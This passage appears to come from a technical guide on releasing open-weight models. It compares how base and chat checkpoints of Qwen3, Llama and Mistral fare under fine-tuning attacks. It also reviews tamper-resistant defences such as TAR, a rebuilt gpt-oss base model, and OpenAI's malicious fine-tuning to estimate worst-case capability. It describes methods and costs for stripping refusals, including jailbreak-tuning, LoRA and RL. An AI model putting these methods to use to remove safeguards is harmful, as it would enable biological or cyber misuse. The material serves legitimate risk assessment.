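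A tester shouldn't rely on these refusals, because they depend heavily on the prompt. In the discussion of the forum post, one base model refused every harmful request when the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found far more fragile refusals in a base model from the Olmo family. The researchers supplied the first few characters of the answer and let the model continue. The model gave harmful answers to 0.2% of unsafe requests with one opening and to 42.4% with another that differed only in punctuation and spacing. A third opening made it refuse harmless requests too, including one about stopping a Python program.

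Small changes to a prompt can also get past a chat model's refusals, but safety tuning at least trains the model to refuse across many wordings, which ordinary pretraining does not. A single refusal rate for a base model is therefore close to meaningless unless the tester reports the prompt format, and the rate that matters for a release is the lowest one across a reasonable range of formats.

One of those formats should be plain text for the model to continue, since that is what a base model does best. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) used such a test on its own base models and found an attack success rate of 9.89% for the ordinary one. Olmo's rate was much higher, at 42.4%, but the two tests used different models and prompts, so the figures can't rank the models. They do show that two reasonable-looking measurements of a base model's safety can differ widely.

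### Both checkpoints under tampering

Prompting alone gives a lower limit on the misuse a checkpoint allows, because an attacker can also change the weights. Developers also need to know which checkpoint becomes more harmful after such changes. Hossain and colleagues have the best evidence on this so far, because they attacked base and chat versions of the same models in the same way.

The researchers tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of one Llama chat model with extra hardening. Of the nine attacks, six train the model on harmful data, and two train it on harmless text to imitate a developer who damages the safeguards by accident. The ninth changes the model's internal activations but not its weights. For each model and each of the eight training attacks, an automatic search tried 40 configurations. Among the configurations that lowered the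 model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, by no more than 10%, the researchers kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score.

The 10% limit is relative, so a model that starts at 50% accuracy may fall to 45%. Without the limit, the search favors models that comply with harmful requests but have lost much of their capability. When the researchers removed it, full fine-tuning of the Qwen3 8B chat model produced a high harm score but cut MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%.

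MMLU-Pro is a sensible choice for this limit but doesn't cover every skill. In the runs where MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores on tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding fell by as much in 79% to 89% of cases. Scores on LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology research skills, showed no relation to MMLU-Pro scores. A tester worried about biological misuse should therefore set the limit on a biology test. Otherwise, an attack that ruins the model's biology skills could be counted as a success.

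For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the harm score above 0.74. Among the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no special defences, the highest score for each model was between 0.86 and 0.90. The most effective attack was jailbreak-tuning, which produced the highest score for 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Plain fine-tuning on harmful data was almost as effective, averaging 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA. A developer who runs only plain fine-tuning will get a roughly correct estimate of the potential harm but will often miss the worst case.

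Tampering has a much larger effect than the choice of checkpoint, and which checkpoint allows more misuse depends on the model family. The researchers graded every answer with both GPT-4o-mini and a small local model. The local model gave lower scores overall but produced the same ranking, and its average scores over the malicious attacks are available for seven pairs.

| Model | Base model after tampering | Chat model after tampering | More harmful |
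|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 | Base |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 | Base |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 | Base |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 | Base |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 | Chat |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 | Chat |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 | Chat |

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the Qwen3 4B chat model had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.76 under malicious attacks, and its base model 0.84. The worst-case scores were closer, at 0.85 and 0.89. After tampering, the chat model refused 15% of the time and the base model 9%. The chat model's answers were also a little less specific (4.60 against 4.76) and less convincing (4.51 against 4.65). Putting these average ratings and refusal rates into the StrongREJECT formula reproduces both average scores. About three fifths of the difference between them comes from refusals, and the rest from weaker answers.

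Some of that apparent resistance may come from incoherent answers. In the check by hand, five of the chat model's ten answers were incoherent before anyone had tampered with the model. Qwen3 chat models are reasoning models, and the test's prompt format or length limits may have suited them badly. An attacker would fix such a problem in an afternoon. Hossain and colleagues are also cautious, calling the post-trained Qwen3 models "not very clearly safer".

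In the Llama family, the chat models were more harmful than the base models after tampering, apparently because tampering removed their refusals but not the skill at answering questions that they had learned from instruction tuning. At 8B, both versions refused 10% of the time, and the chat model's answers were slightly more specific (4.82 against 4.78). At 1B, the difference was larger because the base model refused more often (20% against 12%) and gave vaguer answers (4.33 against 4.71).

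Before tampering, Mistral 7B's chat model scored 0.64 and its base model 0.31. The base model's lower score seems to reflect incoherence rather than safety, since four of its ten answers checked by hand were incoherent. After LoRA fine-tuning, nine of its ten answers were direct replies, the same number as for the chat model. The chat model's worst-case score was 0.90, among the highest in the study.

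Small models can look resistant for the same reason. After tampering, the 0.6B Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 and the 8B one 0.84. They refused about equally often, but the smaller model wrote worse answers. A developer who tests a small model in place of a larger one from the same family would underestimate the risk.

### What the base model adds to the release

If H_chat and H_base are the worst harm scores that an attacker can reach from each checkpoint with the same effort, publishing the base model adds

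Δ = max(H_chat, H_base) − H_chat,

which is zero whenever the chat model is already the worse of the two. For Qwen3 4B this gives 0.89 − 0.85 = 0.04. For the Llama 3 models, where the tampered chat model scores higher, it gives about zero. So on this measure a base model adds a little risk in one family and practically none in the other.

Chance could account for a difference of 0.04, since each worst case is the maximum over several hundred training runs. The average over attacks is probably the steadier comparison. Hossain and colleagues read it as a sign of how much an attacker would need to search to find an attack that works. The average differs by 0.08 for Qwen3 4B, and the base model is worse at every size in the family. An attacker with little time or skill would therefore gain more from the Qwen3 base model than the difference in worst cases suggests.

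Nobody can yet predict from a model's family whether the base or chat checkpoint will allow more misuse, so a developer has to run the attacks on both checkpoints of its own release. Alibaba and Mistral have not disclosed how they did their safety training, so the difference the study found between Qwen and Llama can't be attributed to any particular method.

There is also almost no evidence about large base models. The study's preliminary tests above 8 billion parameters covered two chat models, with 30 trials per attack. Under harmful LoRA fine-tuning, Qwen3 32B reached 0.86 and Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8B chat models in the same families. The larger models were no more resistant, but the tests included no base model, so they can't be used to calculate Δ.

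The harm score misses much of the difference between the two checkpoints. StrongREJECT grades single written answers, so it can't detect any skill at long tasks that post-training added. The score correlates moderately (0.66) with a benchmark of requests for help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks, but that benchmark also measures willingness to assist. Testers need a separate capability test for each checkpoint after tampering, in the field of harm that concerns them.

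### How tamper-resistant tuning works

The results so far are for models whose developers made no special effort to prevent tampering. Tamper-resistant tuning is meant to make the safeguards survive further training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) applies the best-known method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), to the 8B chat model of Llama 3.

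TAR starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. In each round, the training procedure simulates a short fine-tuning attack on the current weights and measures how harmful the attacked model has become. It then adjusts the original weights, before the attack, so that the same kind of attack would achieve less. Written out, the method looks for weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ).

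Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over a set of such attacks. L_TR is low if the attacked model still fails at the harmful task, and L_retain is low if the unattacked model handles harmless text as before. The two factors λ set how much each goal counts. Working out exactly how a change in θ affects the result of an attack would take a lot of computation, so the method treats the attack as a fixed shift of the weights that doesn't depend on θ.

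The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the attacked model for being uncertain about its next token. After enough rounds, this held the attacker back for the entire simulated attack. When they instead made the attacker's training loss as high as possible, the model learned to make the loss explode during the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered.

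They tested the result on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, where guessing gives 25%. On the biology questions, the undefended model scored 70.5%. With TAR, it scored 28.1% before fine-tuning attacks and averaged 35.2% across 26 of them. With RMU, the best-known earlier method of suppressing such knowledge, it scored 31.2% before the attacks and 64.9% after. On the cybersecurity questions, the model with TAR averaged 28.6% after the attacks, compared with 46.4% for the undefended model.

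These averages are impressive, but an attacker needs only one attack that works. The safeguard held less well against some kinds of fine-tuning that need less compute, such as LoRA, and against some learning rates that differed from those in the simulated attacks. It also made the model worse at ordinary tasks. In the biology experiment, accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects fell from 67.3% to 54.7%, and the average drop across the three fields was 10.6 percentage points.

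TAR did less to protect refusals, which is what most developers would want it for. Across five kinds of fine-tuning attack, harmful requests succeeded an average of 63.9% of the time on the TAR model, compared with 72.5% on the ordinary chat model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation quality score before any attack, from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### How such safeguards fare when others test them

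Hossain and colleagues attacked the TAR model its developers had published. Its worst-case harm score was 0.12 lower than the undefended Llama chat model's 0.88. After malicious attacks it refused 38% of the time, against 10% for the undefended model, so part of the safeguard survived. But before any attack, its MMLU-Pro score was about 0.18, against roughly 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that gap arose because the TAR model often wrote out an answer without giving the letter the test asked for. When a second model graded the answers more leniently, the score rose only to 0.24, so most of the loss was real.

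A model that has lost much of its general ability will also write worse harmful answers, and this probably accounts for some of the 0.12. The same caution applies to the small Qwen3 models.

The same study trained seven defences from scratch on the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B and the chat version of Qwen3 8B. None resisted the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. TAR lowered the average harm score on the Llama chat model from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut MMLU-Pro scores on the Llama models to between 0.07 and 0.09, yet the average harm score after malicious attacks stayed at 0.70 or above. These runs used the settings from the original papers, which may have been poorly suited to the new models.

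To give the defences a fairer chance, the researchers also tuned two of them against a deliberately weak attack, with a short training run and very little harmful data. After this tuning, Booster, one of the two, cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama base model. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every tuned version of both defences ended with a score of 0.82 or higher. A developer who reported only the Qwen3 8B result could badly mislead readers about the model's resistance, even though the result is accurate.

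TAR did somewhat better in a separate test. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, fine-tuning succeeded on 76.6% of harmful requests to an undefended Llama 3.1 8B chat model and on 50.4% with TAR, the largest reduction among the five existing defences compared. The loss of capability was again large, with MMLU accuracy falling from 68.0% to 47.4%. An attacker who fails on half the requests can still rephrase them or try another attack.

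Another common measure is how many training steps a safeguard survives, where one step is a single adjustment of the weights on a small batch of examples. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers on new defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps. When other researchers attacked the defences, the best held for only several hundred. People who build a defence tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind while building it, and it is hard for them to do otherwise, so a developer's own figure for tamper resistance should carry little weight until an outside team has tried to break the safeguard using any attack it chooses.

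### A hardened chat model beside an untouched base model

Suppose Meta had published the TAR version of its 8B chat model together with the ordinary base model. The hardened chat model has a worst-case harm score of 0.76, while the undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, including the base model, all reached at least 0.86. An attacker who takes the easiest route to a harmful model would use the base model, so the worst case for the release would be at least 0.86. Without hardening, it would have been 0.88 or very close to it. Hardening would therefore lower the chat model's worst case by 0.12 but the release's by about 0.02 at most.

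Getting that 0.02 would make the chat model much less capable in general for everyone who uses it. If the developer withheld the base model, the same loss of ability would at least bring the full 0.12.

TAR's threat model has the same gap as the one in *Gradient Immunity*. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers who could spend a large fraction of the cost of pretraining, but when the base model is published, anyone can download what that spending would produce.

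A safeguard in the chat model alone may still protect abilities that came from post-training, but none of the tests described here measured this, since they used multiple-choice questions and single written answers. Such a safeguard can also reduce accidents when businesses fine-tune the chat model on harmless data, and publishing the base model doesn't remove this benefit. In *TamperBench*, fine-tuning on harmless data raised the harm scores of ordinary chat models. CRL, another defence, reduced the average harm score after such training from 0.35 to 0.26 on the Llama 8B chat model, although it made no difference against malicious attacks.

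A developer who wants to publish both checkpoints and still resist deliberate misuse would have to protect the base model as well. Current tuning methods are unlikely to do that, given that TAR had no effect on the Llama base model in the outside test. The main alternative is to keep hazardous material out of the pretraining data, as O'Brien and colleagues did in *Deep Ignorance*, so that neither checkpoint contains the knowledge.

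## Decide whether withholding the base model would help

A developer can also leave the base model out of the release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, a pair of reasoning models with 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. An attacker then has only the chat models to start from. How much harder this makes misuse depends on whether someone can recover something like the base model from a chat model. One researcher had tried this on the smaller gpt-oss model within two weeks of its release.

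### Reasons for withholding a base model

OpenAI doesn't seem to have explained publicly why it released gpt-oss without a base model. Its help page for gpt-oss covers licences, fine-tuning and privacy but doesn't mention a base model. The model card describes OpenAI's training and its approach to safety testing but doesn't give a reason either. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that anyone following the field would have expected the omission.

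Microsoft has said more about its Phi models. In *Base model*, a Hugging Face discussion thread about Phi-4, the user mrfakename asked whether the company would release the base version. A Microsoft account replied that safety guidelines made this difficult, because a model without post-training "can say unwanted things". *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) also attributes the lack of a Phi-4 base model to safety concerns, citing the model's technical report. Microsoft's reply seems to be about what a base model might say to an ordinary user, which is a much smaller problem than deliberate misuse. A clear warning on the download page would solve much of it.

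OpenAI may also have had legal reasons. Lambert points out that many copyright lawsuits are still undecided and that American companies can't withdraw an open model once they release it. A base model that recites passages from books would be awkward for such a company. This is a guess, but a tester still shouldn't treat the absence of a base model as evidence that the developer found it dangerous.

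### The rebuilt gpt-oss-20b-base

Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech who also worked at Meta, released gpt-oss-20b-base in August 2025. VentureBeat (2025) reported that he had first tried to get base-model text out of gpt-oss with clever prompts, which didn't work. After talking with John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, he tried another idea. If post-training leaves most of a model's earlier knowledge in place, a small correction to the weights might restore its earlier behaviour.

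Morris trained a LoRA adapter on about 20,000 ordinary web documents to make the model continue plain text again without teaching it anything new. According to his model card, *gpt-oss-20b-base*, the adapter had 60.2 million parameters, or 0.3% of the model's 21.0 billion. Training took four days on eight Nvidia H200 processors.

Morris's run used eight H200 processors for four days, or 8 × 4 × 24 = 768 processor-hours. OpenAI says that training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million H100-hours and that the smaller one, which Morris started from, took almost ten times less, so roughly 210,000. His run therefore used 768 / 210,000, or under 0.4%, of the processor time that went into the smaller model. An H200 has more and faster memory than an H100, but even if one H200-hour were worth two H100-hours, the share would be about 0.7%.

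The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, estimates the computing cost of the smaller model at $420,000 to $840,000, which implies $2 to $4 per processor-hour. At those prices, Morris's run would cost about $1,500 to $3,100, not counting failed attempts or his own time. The work also took some skill. The available software often crashed on mixture-of-experts models, so he wrote his own program to manage the training.

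Morris worked only on the smaller model. The larger one activates 5.1 billion parameters for each token instead of 3.6 billion, so processing the same documents would take about 1.4 times as much arithmetic and require machines with much more memory.

### What Morris recovered

In the examples on its card, the rebuilt model behaves like a base model. Given a question about the capital of France, it continues with questions about the president of Peru and the number of ounces in a pound. VentureBeat reports that it also gives instructions gpt-oss would refuse to give, including how to build a weapon. Neither Morris's card nor the news report includes a refusal rate or a harm score, so the size of the change is unknown.

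After the extra training, the model still sometimes answers as a polite chatbot if a prompt looks like a conversation between a human and an assistant. In gpt-oss's own chat format it can still reason through problems, though less well than before. The training seems to have stopped the model from treating every text as a conversation, but left much of what it had learned about how an assistant behaves. Someone studying the effects of pretraining would see this as contamination. An attacker may not mind it, since some of the reasoning skill that post-training added also survived.

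Morris told critics that he had "recovered the base model's *distribution* with some error". He doesn't claim to have recovered the original weights, since many different sets of weights can closely reproduce a distribution, meaning the model's next-token probabilities. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen did recover exact weights in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024), but their method needs several LoRA fine-tunes of the same hidden model.

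The error in Morris's claim has a precise meaning. Let p(v | x) be the probability that the real base model gives to token v after the text x, and q(v | x) the probability from the rebuilt model. A standard measure of the difference is

D(x) = Σ_v p(v | x) log [p(v | x) / q(v | x)],

averaged over many texts x. It is zero only when the two models agree completely. Working it out requires p, so nobody outside OpenAI can check how large the error is.

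Morris also tested six excerpts from books, and the rebuilt model reproduced three of them word for word. Some memorised text therefore survived post-training and could be recovered. This result doesn't measure how far the rebuilt model differs from the real base model, which might have reproduced all six or only the same three. A more useful test would use many more excerpts and also try them on the unmodified chat model, to measure how much of the recitation was due to the extra training.

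### Checking a rebuild against a real base model

Researchers can run the missing check on another model family by taking a chat model whose real base model is public, rebuilding a base model from the chat weights alone, and comparing it with the real one. VentureBeat reported that Morris planned to try his method on non-reasoning chat models such as Qwen's, which would make this comparison possible. He doesn't appear to have published a result, and nobody else seems to have run the full test.

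*Less Loss, Fixed Weights* (Yang, 2026) provides some evidence of how far a rebuild would have to go. Yang measured how much worse chat models predict ordinary web text than their own base models do, using about a million tokens. The gap is in nats per token, the unit of pretraining loss when it is computed with natural logarithms. A gap of Δ means that, as a geometric average, the chat model gives the real next token e^(−Δ) times the probability the base model gives it.

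| Chat model | Gap to its base model (nats per token) | Probability of the real next token, against the base model | Share of the gap that a fixed correction closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.423 | 34% lower | 23% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.354 | 30% lower | 36% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.114 | 11% lower | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.050 | 5% lower | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.028 | 3% lower | 6% |

The last column comes from an attempt to undo the damage without changing the network's weights. The correction makes the probability of token v proportional to exp(z_v(x)/T + b_v), where z_v(x) is the model's raw score for the token, the temperature T makes all predictions more or less confident, and b_v is a fixed bonus or penalty for each of 4,096 common tokens. The bonuses and penalties alone closed less than 10% of any gap. Adding the temperature still left most of the gap, so a rebuild probably has to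 change the weights, as Morris did. Yang also damaged a tiny artificial model at random, and the same kind of correction recovered 29% of the loss, so a partial recovery isn't evidence of what post-training did to a model.

These gaps suggest that Qwen2.5 would be too easy a subject for the rebuilding test. Its 7B chat model is already within 5% of its base on this measure, so a close match after rebuilding would prove little. OLMo-2 is a harder test, and its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes checkpoints from several stages of post-training. The gap for the 7B model was 0.165 after supervised instruction tuning and 0.329 after the preference training that followed, so a tester could compare checkpoints to see whether heavier post-training makes the base harder to recover. Part of OLMo-2's larger gap may come from the choice of text, which probably resembles what its base model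 trained on. Yang's study is also small and exploratory, and none of its models had the heavy reasoning training that gpt-oss had.

The test needs a control for the extra training itself. Practice on web text improves almost any model's predictions of web text, including those of a real base model, so a rebuilt model could match the original's loss simply because it has had more practice. Yang dealt with a similar problem by fitting the correction to both models and counting only the additional benefit to the chat model. For a rebuild, the tester would train the real base model on the same documents and calculate

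share recovered = 1 − (L_rebuilt − L_base+) / (L_chat − L_base),

where each L is the loss on text that played no part in the training and L_base+ is the loss of the real base model after its extra practice. A share near 1 would mean a nearly complete recovery on that text.

Models with similar average loss on web text can still differ in the behaviour that matters for misuse. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined this more directly by comparing a Qwen base model, its chat model, and the chat model after further training on insecure code. The chat model assigned a very low probability to an example of a harmful reply, while the base model and the retrained chat model assigned it much higher probabilities, similar to each other. The paper interprets this as a return to earlier behaviour. Other kinds of damage to the chat model could also make a harmful reply more likely, so this is weaker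 evidence than a full comparison of the base and retrained models, but it fits Morris's account.

A developer has the real base model and can do all this before publishing anything. It should also tamper with the rebuilt and real base models in the same way and compare their harm scores, because a rebuild that is poor by a researcher's standards may serve an attacker just as well as the original.

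### How much withholding could cost an attacker

Let R be the cost of rebuilding a base model, and suppose that the rebuilt one is as useful to an attacker as the original. With c_chat and c_base as the costs of misusing each checkpoint, as before, withholding the base model raises the attacker's cost by

G = min(c_chat, R + c_base) − min(c_chat, c_base),

which can never be more than R.

In the earlier invented example, the hardened chat model cost $50,000 to misuse and the base model $300. If the developer withholds the base model and rebuilding it costs $2,300, about the middle of the estimate for Morris's run, an attacker pays $2,600 to rebuild and misuse it. Withholding therefore adds $2,300 to the attacker's cost, rather than the $49,700 the developer might have expected. If the chat model is unhardened and costs $50 to misuse, withholding the base model adds nothing.

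Only the first person has to pay to rebuild a base model. Morris put his approximate base model of gpt-oss-20b on Hugging Face under a permissive licence, so anyone could then download it for free. The site soon listed three compressed versions of it.

The limit on G no longer holds if the hardened chat model also resists being turned back into a base model. Nobody knows how well current defences would resist this. Morris managed it with gpt-oss, which OpenAI had trained to refuse, but that doesn't show what would happen to a model with a defence such as TAR. The outside tests of such defences described earlier used fine-tuning and other attacks on the chat model, but none tried to rebuild a base model from it. A developer who withholds the base model to protect a hardened chat model should therefore also test whether training on ordinary text can rebuild the base model, because a defence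 built to withstand training on harmful data may not prevent this.

If the rebuild succeeds with little effort and the base model is too dangerous to publish, then so is the chat model, at least for the capabilities the rebuild recovers.

### Choosing what to publish

Developers can also delay the base model, limit who gets it, or publish only the smaller ones.

| Choice | What an attacker loses | What research loses |
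|---|---|---|
| Publish the base model | Nothing | Nothing |
| Withhold it | At most the cost of a rebuild, unless the chat model resists rebuilding | Comparisons before and after post-training, and a clean start for adaptation |
| Delay it | Access during the delay | Time |
| Give it to vetted researchers | The same as with withholding, until a copy leaks | Access for people who don't qualify, and easy checking of results |
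| Publish only the smaller base models | Whatever the larger base model adds | Work that needs a large base model |

Lambert argued in Interconnects that OpenAI should accept more risk to make its models easier to modify, for example by releasing the base models. In another thread that mrfakename started, a user of the earlier Phi-3 model wanted its base model in order to adapt it to other languages. The thread ends with a complaint that the only alternative was to train on top of an instruct model the writer considered terrible.

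For research, a base model rebuilt from the chat model is a poor substitute for the original, because researchers can't use it to find out what post-training changed. When *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* compared base and chat models on their knowledge of population statistics, Phi-4 was the only model without a base version. Withholding the original therefore deprives researchers of something they need, while an attacker can often use a rebuilt one. For a chat model with ordinary safety tuning, this is a strong argument for publishing the base model too, provided that the release as a whole has passed its tests.

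The loss to research varies between models. A commenter in the Phi-4 thread thought its base model would hardly be interesting because so much of the training data was synthetic. Some users thezvi quotes suspected that OpenAI had also pretrained gpt-oss mainly on synthetic text. If they are right, the gpt-oss base model would be less useful than most for studying what a network learns from the web.

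A developer that withholds the base model can still release it later, so a delay is attractive when the tests are inconclusive. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2 in 2019, releasing four sizes of the model between February and November. A delay gives outsiders time to attack the chat model and try to rebuild the base model. It also harms research less for a base model than for most chat models, because people go on using base models for years. Lambert calls small base models "longer term" artifacts.

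Other open models may also catch up during the delay, which would lower the marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models already make possible. OpenAI made this kind of comparison for the chat model and found that on most of its biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. thezvi objects that every developer can reason this way, match the last release and go slightly further, so that the risk gradually rises without anyone being responsible for much of it. He adds that comparing scores leaves out how easy a model is to run. Kimi K2, one of the rivals OpenAI considered, has a trillion parameters, while gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80-gigabyte processor. A developer who delays a base model should therefore decide in advance which test results would justify releasing it, and include the cost of running rival models in the comparison.

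Vetted access works only while every recipient keeps the weights private. Meta gave the first Llama models to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted them publicly about a week later. If each of 100 research groups had an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping the model on its own servers and letting researchers run experiments there. Researchers would need to be able to inspect the model's internal activations and fine-tune it, since a text interface alone would rule out much of the work that requires a base model.

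Publishing only the smaller base models is close to what Alibaba did with Qwen3. This suits most of the research Lambert had in mind, but work on human behaviour needs larger models. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models predicted people's responses better than their chat versions in almost every direct comparison. The best model overall was the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and the latest Qwen generations have no base model of comparable size. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but the gap between base and instruction-tuned models has grown with each Qwen generation.

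If a developer publishes only the smaller base models, an attacker who wants the larger model's abilities still has to start from its chat version. If that version resists both tampering and attempts to rebuild the base model from it, this approach keeps most of the protection and much of the research value. Otherwise, withholding the large base model mainly inconveniences researchers.

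## Estimate the worst that a skilled attacker could build

A developer who has chosen which checkpoints to publish still needs to know how dangerous they could become once someone retrains them. The most direct way to find out is malicious fine-tuning, in which a tester trains the model to remove its refusals and raise its harmful abilities as far as possible, then measures the result. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b before its release.

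### What a refusal rate leaves out

Developers of open models have usually estimated possible harm by counting how often the finished model refuses unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that this covers only the released version, which a determined attacker will change. One of their biology tests, Gryphon Free Response, requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts score about 20% on it. The released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, but after malicious fine-tuning it scored higher than the experts.

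A score of zero on such a test can mean that the model refuses or that it lacks the knowledge. An attacker can remove refusals easily, but adding missing knowledge is much harder, so a tester needs to remove the refusals to find out which explanation is correct.

Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls the safeguards in open-weight models "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. That is the right assumption for estimating a worst case, though it overstates how weak the safeguards are for ordinary users.

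### The attacker in OpenAI's test

Wallace and colleagues imagined a technically skilled attacker who had good reinforcement learning software and a seven-figure dollar computing budget, and who could collect specialist data. This attacker could do a lot of further post-training but couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's best training methods, which few real attackers could match.

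The attacker's seven-figure budget might cover the computing used to train gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI spent 2.1 million processor-hours on it, which would cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million at the $2 to $4 per hour implied by the estimate for the smaller model. So the assumption that this attacker couldn't train a model from scratch depends mostly on their lack of expertise and data, and on the cost of failed attempts. A published base model would spare them much of that work.

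Meta assumed a much less skilled attacker in its preparedness report on Code World Model, a coding model. It assumed that a malicious user wouldn't be an expert in developing language models, so it left out malicious fine-tuning. But one expert could retrain the model and share it with everyone else.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, tracks biological and chemical capability, cyber capability, and AI self-improvement. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss for biology and cyberattacks. They left out self-improvement because they thought the model was far from a dangerous level and a little more training was unlikely to change that. The level that mattered for the release is called High, which a model reaches in biology by giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

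### Removing refusals and training for biology

The first stage was further reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general ability on tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The refusals of gpt-oss would therefore have provided very little protection against this attacker.

For biology, the researchers also trained the model in web browsing and on specialist material. They compared the result with human experts, three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), and a version of o3 without refusals. OpenAI had judged o3, a closed model, to be below High.

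| Biology test | What it covers | Expert score | gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3, about level with the open models |
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical knowledge that experts seldom write down | 80% | One point above o3, about level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek |
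| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3, clearly above the open models |

The one-point lead over o3 is best treated as a tie. In OpenAI's model card, which used the release version of gpt-oss rather than the paper's slightly earlier checkpoint, o3 comes first on that test too.

The results suggest that the model had more trouble with laboratory work than with book knowledge. It still fell short of the experts after the researchers added training material aimed at finding errors in procedures. Asking the model the same question several times and taking its most common answer didn't help either.

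SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. The tests didn't include Qwen3 Thinking or Kimi K2, which came out after SecureBio finished. The browsing software used for DeepSeek added some uncertainty, according to the model card, so a gap of 3 to 5 points is only weak evidence that the fine-tuned gpt-oss is more capable.

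### Training for cyberattack

To make gpt-oss better at cyberattacks, the researchers trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system or decodes something to find hidden text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. Training seemed to raise the score on these slightly, but the difference was within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3.

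The tests also included five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to chain several steps together. All models, including o3, scored 0% on these unless they had hints.

Wallace and colleagues give plausible reasons for the small gain. The original model never refused any of the cyber tasks, so removing refusals couldn't help. Browsing didn't help much either, since even after training, the model made no attempt to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures had little to do with cybersecurity. The model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools, or gave up too early on promising ideas. The researchers also tried training on successful solutions from another model and having the model choose among several possible next steps, but no such method added more than four percentage points.

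An attacker can also just keep trying. The earlier formula for the chance of at least one success assumed that tries are independent, but a model often fails repeatedly for the same reason. The researchers allowed for this with

P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)^(n^α),

where p is the chance of success on one try, n is the number of tries, and α is lower the more the tries resemble each other. If α were 0.5, for example, 400 tries would be worth only 20 independent ones. From the measured scores, they estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

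Someone who uses their own machines to search public source code for flaws may be able to make that many tries. This is much less practical against a live system, where hundreds of failed attacks are likely to attract attention. A tester should therefore report scores over many tries and say which kinds of attack would allow that many.

The weak cyber result is also specific to a model from 2025. The large jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 suggests that longer training in tool use could remove the faults that held gpt-oss back. A developer shouldn't assume that malicious fine-tuning for cyberattack will always add so little capability.

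### What the outside reviewers checked

OpenAI showed its method to SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. According to the OpenAI card, these reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked most urgent. OpenAI added training data on laboratory errors and built TroubleshootingBench from procedures that aren't available online. It also reported separately how often the model failed because it refused.

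OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations. One was to give the model better supporting software in every test, so that it could make several attempts and keep the best. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little further gain from doing it in the rest. The other two were to drop ProtocolQA and to run a comparison that accounted for refusals by closed models.

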